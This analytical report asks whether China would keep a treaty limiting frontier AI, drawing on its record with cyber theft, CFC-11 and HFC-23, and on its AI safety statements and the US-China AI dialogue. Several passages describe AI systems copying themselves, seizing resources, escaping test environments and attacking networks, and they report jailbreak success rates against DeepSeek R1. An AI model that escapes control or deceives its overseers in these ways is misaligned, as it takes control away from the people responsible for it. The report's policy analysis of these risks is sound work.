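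The security firm FireEye published the best-known measurements in June 2016, based on 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were in China. It found that intrusions had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and Xi was also purging corrupt officers, some of whom may have been hacking for private profit. At the end of 2015 he reorganized the armed forces, including their hacking units.

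Other evidence showed that the theft had not stopped. CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge. American prosecutors later charged three men at a Chinese security company with stealing designs from the navigation firm Trimble within months of the pledge. In the indictment, prosecutors did not accuse China's government of directing the men, so the charges did not establish that the theft broke the pledge.

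In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese hacking had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was now well beyond its bounds. A month later, the United States charged two men with running a long hacking campaign together with China's Ministry of State Security. American and British officials said the campaign violated the agreement.

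The decline is disputed because security firms can count only the intrusions they find. China was moving this work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful, so better concealment may explain some of the apparent decline. Joyce had access to classified intelligence and still thought the drop was real, so concealment probably doesn't explain all of it. If he was right, China cut back while it feared sanctions and expanded again within about three years, as relations with Washington got worse.

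### How air stations traced the CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make the bubbles in insulating foam. It destroys ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere, so countries agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. China joined in 1991. A fund paid for by rich countries helped Chinese factories switch to substitutes, and by 2010 China had reported that production had ended.

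Stations far from industry measure the amount of CFC-11 in the air worldwide. With production over, the amount should have kept falling by about 0.8 percent a year, but after 2013 the decline slowed to about 0.5 percent. In May 2018, scientists led by a team at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that someone was probably making the gas again. They estimated that annual emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes higher than in 2002–2012, plus or minus 5,000. The northern hemisphere's share of the gas had grown, so the source was probably there.

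A second team used stations closer to industry to find the source. At Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, CFC-11 levels jump when the wind brings in polluted air. The jumps grew after 2012, while stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded signs of falling emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The scientists used weather data to simulate where each plume came from and estimate how much gas would explain the readings. They wrote in Dialogue Earth that the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces.

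The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel reviewed these results in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). It put the increase from eastern China at 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 4,000. That was 60 percent of the global rise, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 100 percent. Most of the rest of Asia, Africa and South America had no monitoring stations nearby, and nobody knows where the remainder came from. The panel concluded that the Chinese gas came from new production, not from old foam. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had also risen in eastern China, from about 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year.

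The Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group, looked for buyers of CFC-11 and reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas and described this as common practice in their industry. A Shandong factory owner quoted in BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories* said it was cheaper than its substitutes.

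At first, China rejected EIA's allegations. Its delegate to a treaty meeting in July 2018 denounced them as "baseless accusations" and said early checks did not support them, according to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. Within weeks, the Chinese embassy in London acknowledged that inspectors had found CFC-11 at one of the named companies and had uncovered two illegal producers, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. At the next meeting, in November, China admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak."

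China described its crackdown in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials demolished one secret factory behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and two hidden in idle industrial buildings in Henan. They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and another 656 the next summer. They also gave provinces portable detectors and stationed inspectors at all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. An industry fund offered informants up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

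By 2019, annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017, give or take 3,000, and global emissions were back to their earlier level. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. Exposure was probably not the only reason emissions fell. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, had dropped around 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions fell around 2017. Some producers may therefore have cut back before the exposure, perhaps because of Beijing's general campaign against polluting factories. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the drop in CFC-12 has lasted.

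### State cheating and weak enforcement

No public evidence suggests that China's leaders ordered the CFC-11 production or knew about it. They had little reason to want it, since the savings went to foam makers while China's reputation and foreign funding were at risk. Yang explains how they could have missed it. Regulators thought CFC-11 had disappeared, so they were not looking for it. Officials often inspect the roughly 50 companies licensed to make ozone-depleting chemicals in China. But many small firms make foam, and they were buying CFC-11 already mixed into other chemicals, so inspectors could find it only by testing the mixtures.

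This explanation doesn't clear the Chinese state entirely. One producer told undercover investigators that local officials called to warn him before inspections. Inspectors also found only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 in the secret factories, while air stations had measured extra emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year. Most producers either escaped the inspectors or had already closed. In the 2018 campaign, China fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, roughly $200,000.

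How a government responds when a violation is discovered may reveal more about its intentions than the violation does. A government that never meant to break the rule has reason to fix the problem and let others confirm the fix, as China largely did with CFC-11.

China has done less well with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. Since 2021 the Montreal Protocol has required China to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable." *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the readings at Gosan that eastern China alone released 5,600 tonnes in 2023, give or take 700. China reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country that year. It reported 938 tonnes for 2024, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a review by TEAP, the treaty's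 technical panel.

Small hidden workshops are a poor explanation for the gap this time, because China's figure covers 23 known facilities. Liu Yuan, an environment ministry official, told Undark (2023) that the ministry was looking into the issue, but the gap remained in the next year's data. Emissions from eastern China have fallen by about 30 percent since 2019. The technical panel also cannot explain a worldwide gap of about 10,000 tonnes, which is more than eastern China's entire emissions. Northwestern Europe also emits more than it reports, though in far smaller amounts. Outsiders cannot tell from air samples whether the factories are misreporting to Beijing or Beijing is passing on figures it doubts.

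### Could Beijing make its own labs comply?

Chinese companies could similarly fail to follow Beijing's orders under an AI treaty, even if China's leaders meant to keep it. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns, when leaders demand it. If senior officials wanted a lab to succeed, a regulator might accept a low estimate of how much compute the lab had used. Several such small concessions could add up to a violation that no top leader had decided on.

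Local governments are another weak point, because officials win promotion partly by attracting investment. During the campaign against smog that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their factories. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Anhui province has a similar stake in the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has one in its data centers, so either provincial government might warn a company before an inspection.

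Labs could also deceive every level of government. A company might train several models, each below a compute limit, and then combine them. In 2023 Google suspended the shopping app Pinduoduo after researchers found that versions of it exploited security flaws in customers' phones. Apparently nobody inside the company was able or willing to stop the practice.

However, Beijing has shown that it can force its largest technology companies to comply within days. In November 2020 it halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion, two days before trading was to begin. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although Chinese regulators had urged it to wait. Regulators opened an investigation two days later, removed its app from stores and eventually fined it $1.2 billion. Also in 2021, China limited children to three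 hours of online games a week and made game companies enforce the rule.

Beijing controls companies best when its leaders care about the result and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI labs resemble the 50 licensed chemical producers more than the foam workshops, since few companies have enough chips for the largest training runs and all of them depend on official goodwill. If a leading Chinese lab did a huge forbidden training run, other governments could reasonably suspect that Beijing had allowed it. Beijing could more believably blame weak enforcement if the violator were a small company using rented or smuggled chips, and that excuse would apply to more of the dangerous projects if distillation or better methods let small ones approach the frontier.

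An agreement could allow for both problems by using central and foreign inspectors and excluding local officials from the checks. China already accepts international inspectors at some civilian nuclear sites. These rules would not help against a violation that the leadership itself wanted.

### What went with compliance

China's best-known open refusal to comply concerns the South China Sea. In July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague, acting under a maritime treaty that China had ratified, issued a binding ruling that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. China, which had refused to take part in the case, declared the ruling void and kept the military bases it had built there. The Philippines, which had brought the case, was too weak to punish China for defying the ruling.

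| Commitment | Could outsiders measure compliance? | Cost to China | Could a partner retaliate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rulings | Yes, for formal rules | Usually low | Yes, but slowly | Mostly obeyed, often narrowly |
| Phase One purchases | Yes | High | Yes, but tariffs were already in place | Broken |
| Cyber theft pledge | Partly | High | Yes, with sanctions | Theft fell, then grew again |
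| CFC-11 ban | Yes | Low | Yes, by cutting funds | Violated by firms, then mostly fixed |
| HFC-23 rule | Partly | Low | Little sign of it | Large gap remains |
| South China Sea ruling | Yes | Very high | Barely | Rejected |

China complied best where outsiders could measure compliance, China gave up little by complying and a partner could retaliate. The CFC-11 case met all three conditions. Japan warned that it might find it hard to keep financing the treaty's fund at the same level. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* describes a review that opened the way to financial penalties, though Yang notes that China never received one. Measurement alone was not enough, since everyone could see that China was missing its purchase targets and keeping its bases. China also fell short on HFC-23, even though burning the gas is cheap and Chinese factories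 once earned carbon credits for doing it.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of three features, and someone looking for a different pattern could probably find one. Still, an agreement to limit frontier AI would require a large sacrifice from China, as did the commitments on purchases, hacking and the South China Sea. Of those three, only the hacking pledge coincided with a change in the direction Washington wanted, and China had reason to fear new sanctions at the time. The improvement lasted perhaps two or three years, which would be long enough for a short pacing deal but not for a permanent halt.

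## What has China said and done about AI safety?

China has never agreed to a limit on frontier AI, so it has no record of keeping or breaking one. It has made official statements on AI safety for several years, issued many domestic rules and reached a few understandings with the United States. A government that planned to cheat could make the same statements, but they still show what Beijing asks for when it chooses its own words.

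These statements are harder to interpret in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* AI may mean a system that stays under human control, one that foreign hackers can't break into, or one that never criticizes the Communist Party.

### What Beijing has asked for

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road program. In it, China calls for AI that "always remains under human control" and for testing systems according to their level of risk. It also objects to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before.

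Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The signatories listed unintended "issues of control" among the risks of frontier AI but did not commit to limiting anything.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its third plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy. Its decision includes a promise to set up oversight systems for AI safety, in a passage on public security that also covers food safety, drug safety and biological hazards. The same decision lists AI among the strategic industries the Party wants to promote. An official study guide told Party members to avoid "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety." These texts are better evidence of what leaders think than a speech to foreigners, because their main readers were Chinese officials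 who would have to act on them.

Xi returned to the subject in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. He said AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. But most of the session was about helping China catch up in chips and basic software.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan that July. Most of its 13 points concern data, infrastructure, energy use and help for poorer countries. The point on safety proposes risk tests, research on making models easier to interpret, and sharing information about threats. Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. China said the organization would promote cooperation, common standards and wider access to AI, but did not propose that it carry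 out inspections.

Xi Jinping repeatedly called for international cooperation on AI in 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the White House on September 24, he told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths "rather than guard against each other." Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that he also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. At a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, he again asked for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI that always stays under human control, according to Xinhua.

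| Chinese statement | Loss of control | Limits on frontier AI | Verification between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Asks for lasting human control | None | None |
| Third plenum decision, 2024 | Only a general promise of AI safety | None | None, since it covers domestic oversight |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Lists controllability as a principle | None | None, though it favors sharing test methods |
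| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed 2025 | Not a stated purpose | None | None |
| Xi's remarks to Trump, 2026 | Asks for human control | None | None |

These texts repeatedly mention human control, but none of them would stop a Chinese lab from training a larger model or allow foreigners to check what the lab was doing. The phrase "under human control" is also easy to agree with, because a developer can apply it to any model that has not yet escaped human control.

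At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This contrast makes China look slightly more committed to regulation than it was, since China was calling for coordination in general terms and had not offered to accept any particular rule.

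### Rules for Chinese companies

China regulates AI companies more heavily than one would expect from its diplomacy. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots or other generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow interim rules. If the service could influence public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator reported that 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025.

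A technical document from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of these, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The developer also needs a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those that testers try. A further test checks that the model doesn't refuse too many harmless questions.

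The 31 risks begin with content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the political system. The list also includes discrimination, violations of privacy and theft of trade secrets. A model could pass the assessment and still be able to help design a pathogen or copy itself to another server, because the questions mainly test what it will say.

These rules slowed Chinese companies down. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, after the regulator had approved it. By then, OpenAI's ChatGPT had been available elsewhere for nine months. Beijing was willing to slow an important industry to keep control of public speech, but it might not do the same to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

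The rules also apply too late for a restraint agreement. They cover services that companies offer to the public in China but exempt internal research and development, so a lab can train a model of any size without registering it. If the most dangerous work happens inside a lab before release, as people who fear loss of control expect, the current rules would not cover it. Beijing would need a new law or order to enforce a cap on training, but its regulator already knows the companies, and they are used to obeying it.

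China has dealt with the risk of losing control over AI mainly through voluntary guidance. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future systems might acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The second version, issued a year later, added more on the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommended ways for people to interrupt a system in an emergency.

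The framework is some of the best evidence that Chinese officials know about the danger and take it at least somewhat seriously. A body under the internet regulator wrote it largely for Chinese companies, and its description of loss of control is similar to what an American safety group might write. But a company that ignores the framework faces no penalty. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules but doesn't set any itself.

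### Who tests for dangerous abilities

In February 2025, at an event around the Paris AI summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research institute under the industry ministry. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that the network's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It has no power of its own to demand access to a company's model, and China has no exact equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models before their release.

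Some members do test for extreme risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework that sets "red lines" for dangerous abilities and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models for skills such as hacking, helping with biological weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves. It reported that several had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The Shanghai government backs the laboratory, so this was state-supported research on loss of control, and foreigners could read the results.

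In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for risks and set up safety teams. Unlike the commitments that OpenAI, Google and others had made at a summit in Seoul that May, the Chinese commitments did not require companies to say which risks would make them stop developing a model.

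One Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. It missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework with risk thresholds, as did some other signatories. This is a small example of a Chinese company failing to keep a promise on AI safety, but the Chinese government had not made that promise.

DeepSeek did better in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. The company added an account of its safety tests, in which it rated R1's safety about average among leading models and admitted that users could weaken it with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. That month the US government's testing center reported that a newer version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The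 center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and it picked the models for comparison. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain by the choice of models alone.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Of the Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. The graders relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a firm that ran good tests and kept the results private would have scored badly.

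This secrecy matters for an agreement even if the companies' private testing is excellent. If the United States and China agreed to pause once a model could do a certain share of AI research by itself, each would need to trust the other's measurements. At the end of 2025, most Chinese developers published no results on this kind of ability.

### Scientists who have signed joint statements

Some of the strongest Chinese support for limits on AI has come from scientists. Since October 2023, meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese researchers together with Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Participants proposed red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They asked governments to prepare emergency agreements and fund research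 on verification in Venice that September, and called for red lines that others could check in Shanghai in July 2025.

These proposals include points that China's official statements omit. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, went further in October 2025 by signing a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

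The signatories have access to China's leaders but do not hold power themselves. Xi sent Yao a warm personal letter in June 2024. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has taken part in the dialogues, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, another participant, was once a vice foreign minister. They can put ideas in front of the leadership, and some phrases in the official framework resemble their warnings. But none of them can order a lab to stop, and there is no public evidence that the leadership has adopted their red lines. Hinton and Bengio arguably have similarly limited influence on the White House.

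The most senior official to speak in similar terms is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, which runs the country. At Davos in January 2025, he warned that uncontrolled competition between countries would turn AI into a "gray rhino," a large and obvious danger that people ignore, and said China would not take part in an unrestrained race. Seven months later, the State Council published a plan called AI Plus, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. The plan does not contradict Ding, since widespread use of AI is different from a race to superintelligence, but it does show that the government was focusing its effort on adoption.

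### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Anthropic's Chhabra, then on President Biden's National Security Council, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round under Biden.

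Six months later, on November 16, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment China has made to the United States about AI, and both governments reported it in nearly the same words. It required little of either country, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer decide to start a nuclear war. But China had put off accepting such language for some time. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge on their own in 2022.

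Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a new round of talks on it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would be worthwhile because Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. McGuire, as noted earlier, suspects that China wants such talks for a similar reason.

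On September 24, China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, which had just taken place in the US. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the ministry's account, which covers tariffs at length but doesn't include what either side said about AI. Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks gives each side a reason to continue them, because each also wants things from the other on trade. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, as a dispute over Taiwan interrupted the two countries' nuclear talks in 2024.

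The White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" the next day, at the end of Xi's state visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence of any kind, so the name overstates what was agreed. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's official text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The two versions otherwise nearly match. The governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits," meet next in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

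Neither government explained what counted as an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define the term. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. This proposal could cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks foreign networks, but perhaps not one that escapes and does no harm. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

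Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," and rejected any "globalist scheme of control." But Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on September 28 that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua.

Bessent described the American aims most fully on November 10. He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported him saying that the governments were still setting up the incident channel, more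 than six weeks after agreeing on it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The main part of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes only one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to the Foreign Ministry's account, both leaders called for cooperation on AI, but EconoTimes points out that the account names no safety mechanism they agreed on.

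The Americans claimed more when they got home. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Trump spoke of the "joint guardrails" the same day. In the Chinese translation published by Sputnik, he said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules together, so the guardrails do not exist yet if that is what he meant.

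Xi's reported sentence on AI in Shenzhen was about human control in general and did not mention the armed forces. He may have agreed to the military pledge in private, and Chinese readouts often leave out details, but the public evidence that he agreed comes from only one side. Earlier, in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

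### Has the dialogue met?

Its only confirmed meeting was in September, if the session within the trade consultations counts. Both governments seem to have counted it, since they called the November meeting the "next" one.

It is less clear whether the November session took place. On October 8 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The talks were still due on November 17, and nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 23 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, hosted a discussion called *What is next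 for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of officials.

The two governments may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, or they may have treated the presidents' conversation as enough. Either way, the dialogue had not produced a published test method, a definition of an incident or a limit on either country's AI. A missed date would be weak evidence of bad faith by China, since the United States would have missed it too.

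### What outsiders could check

Most of China's promises on AI are not useful evidence about its reliability, because nobody can tell whether China has kept them.

| Commitment | What each side promises | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, since command systems are secret |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Officials exchange views | Whether meetings happen and who attends |
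| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Whether the line works, and some missed warnings |
| Sharing test methods, expected | Useful ways to test models before release | Whether the methods work on one's own models |
| Military AI pledge, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Almost nothing, even after an attack |
| "Joint guardrails," November 2026 | Not public | Nothing until there is a text |

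The military pledge would be hard to verify, because a drone that has picked its own target looks the same from outside as one whose target an officer approved. Even with access to the records, the two governments could disagree about what counts as human involvement. An officer might examine each target for ten minutes, approve a hundred in an hour on a computer's advice, or only watch a screen with a button to cancel. Bessent spoke of any military decision that AI makes, while *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

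Use of the incident channel is easier to check, because some AI incidents would cross borders. If a Chinese model broke out of its test environment and attacked computers in other countries, the victims would probably notice. American investigators might trace the attack to China, and would then know whether Beijing had sent a warning. They wouldn't see an accident that stayed inside a Chinese lab, though it might be more important to hear about.

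China's use of earlier hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused the call. American officials have long complained that China treats crisis talks as a favor to grant when relations are good, and the incident channel would matter most when relations were bad. But neither side had much to lose by waiting a few days over a balloon. A spreading AI system could be damaging Chinese networks too, which would give Beijing a more urgent reason to answer.

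### Concern, delay or influence

Observers explain China's statements on AI safety in three ways. Some think its leaders are sincerely worried. Others, including Dodge and Hochberg, think China wants to slow the United States down while it catches up. A third group thinks China wants to write the rules for AI and gain influence over the countries that adopt them. Governments can have several motives at once, and China's commerce ministry, foreign ministry and internet regulator may have different ones. Still, each explanation implies different behavior.

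Beijing has kept asking for fewer restrictions, especially on chips, when it should have been proposing limits if it mainly wanted to slow the leading country in AI. Its best opportunity to propose them came in September 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies had just asked for a slowdown. China could have praised the idea, offered a treaty and blamed Trump when he refused. Instead, its Foreign Ministry and state media attacked the idea. A patient negotiator might hide its interest to get better terms, but here that would have meant giving up a great deal of public pressure on Washington.

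There is better support for a related suspicion, that China may see safety talks as a way to loosen export controls. Xi's remark about not guarding against each other came just before his offer to continue the AI dialogue, and the Chinese delegation in Geneva raised chip restrictions as soon as it had the chance. Using the talks this way would be ordinary bargaining meant to speed up China's own AI development, and the United States can defend itself by refusing to loosen the controls in exchange for talks.

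The rule-writing explanation fits China's diplomacy well. Beijing wants AI governance centered on the United Nations, where it can count on many developing countries, and it wants a new organization in Shanghai. It dislikes groups that leave it out. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November 2026, Mao Ning responded that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. A seat in the body that sets standards would help Chinese companies sell abroad whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. But this explanation does not account for the documents China wrote for its own officials and developers, because Beijing gains no foreign influence by telling Chinese engineers that AI might try to take control from humans.

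Those domestic documents and the state-backed testing in Shanghai are the best evidence of sincere concern. But China's leaders have not made a real sacrifice for safety. If they were very worried about loss of control, they could use their authority to require tests for dangerous abilities before a large training run, or to stop a developer from releasing a powerful model's weights for anyone to download. The rules described above do neither. China has instead become the main source of powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are public.

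The Chinese government has accepted slower progress in AI for reasons other than safety. It delayed chatbots to control speech. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, apparently to make them use Chinese chips, even though China was short of computing power. The government has not yet slowed AI progress for safety, so it probably gives preventing a loss of control over AI a lower priority than censorship or self-reliance. It may also think that Chinese models are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, and that restraint would therefore be premature.

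On this evidence, China's concern about AI safety is probably real but a low priority, and its diplomacy is mostly about gaining influence and access to technology. This supports part of the defection argument, because Beijing has shown no readiness to accept limits on frontier AI, and everything it has said since 2023 could be cited as a sign that it would stay out of an agreement to impose them. Little in this record suggests that China is eager for a treaty it can break, since it has not asked for one.

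New evidence would have to come from actions that require Beijing to sacrifice something. A Chinese regulator could delay a leading model because of its test results, or let foreign experts repeat the tests. It could be even clearer evidence if China used the incident channel to report, before anyone else had noticed, that one of its own labs had lost control of a system. China would then be giving its main rival embarrassing and valuable information for the sake of safety.

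## Would China join an agreement that Washington proposed?

No American president has offered China a restraint agreement, so anyone predicting China's answer has to reason from its incentives. People who agree that China is behind predict opposite answers. Dodge and Hochberg expect a country that is behind to sign, because a pause holds back the leader. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, expect China to refuse any deal that would keep it in second place for good.

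### Why the same gap supports both predictions

A country that is behind in AI will compare an agreement with where it expects to end up without one. A freeze is attractive if the country expects to fall further behind, but not if it expects to catch up next year, because the freeze would prevent that.

Chinese readers have mostly heard that their country is catching up. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. American estimates are less favorable to China. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead at nine months in late November, up from between three and six months.

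Suppose each country values winning the race at 100, losing it to the other at 10 and a catastrophe at 0, and a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the two are equally likely to win, racing is worth 44 to each (0.8 times the average of 100 and 10). If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth about 66 to the United States and 22 to China. If an agreement that avoids the catastrophe is worth 100 in total, a freeze that preserves the American lead might give the United States 70 and China 30, while a deal that lets China draw level might give each country 50.

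| | Racing is worth (US, China) | Freeze (70, 30) | Parity deal (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | 44, 44 | China refuses | Both gain |
| US has an 80% chance of winning | 66, 22 | Both gain | US refuses |

Dodge and Hochberg's prediction fits the bottom row, and Goldstein and Salib's fits the top one. In both rows, some deal would leave both countries better off, because racing is worth only 88 points in total and avoiding catastrophe would give them another 12 to share. If neither government feared a catastrophe, racing would be worth 110 points in total, and no deal in this example would satisfy both. If both put the risk at 50 percent, racing evenly would be worth only 27.5 points to each, and China would accept even the freeze.

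### Terms that would change the answer

China has the most reason to refuse a freeze at current levels that leaves American chip controls in force. It would still be behind when the deal ended, with fewer chips for the race that followed. This objection can be easy to miss in models of the problem. In Gan's model, mutual restraint benefits both countries because it lowers their costs and the risk of catastrophe without changing either one's share of strategic control. Beijing might refuse because its share would stay the same.

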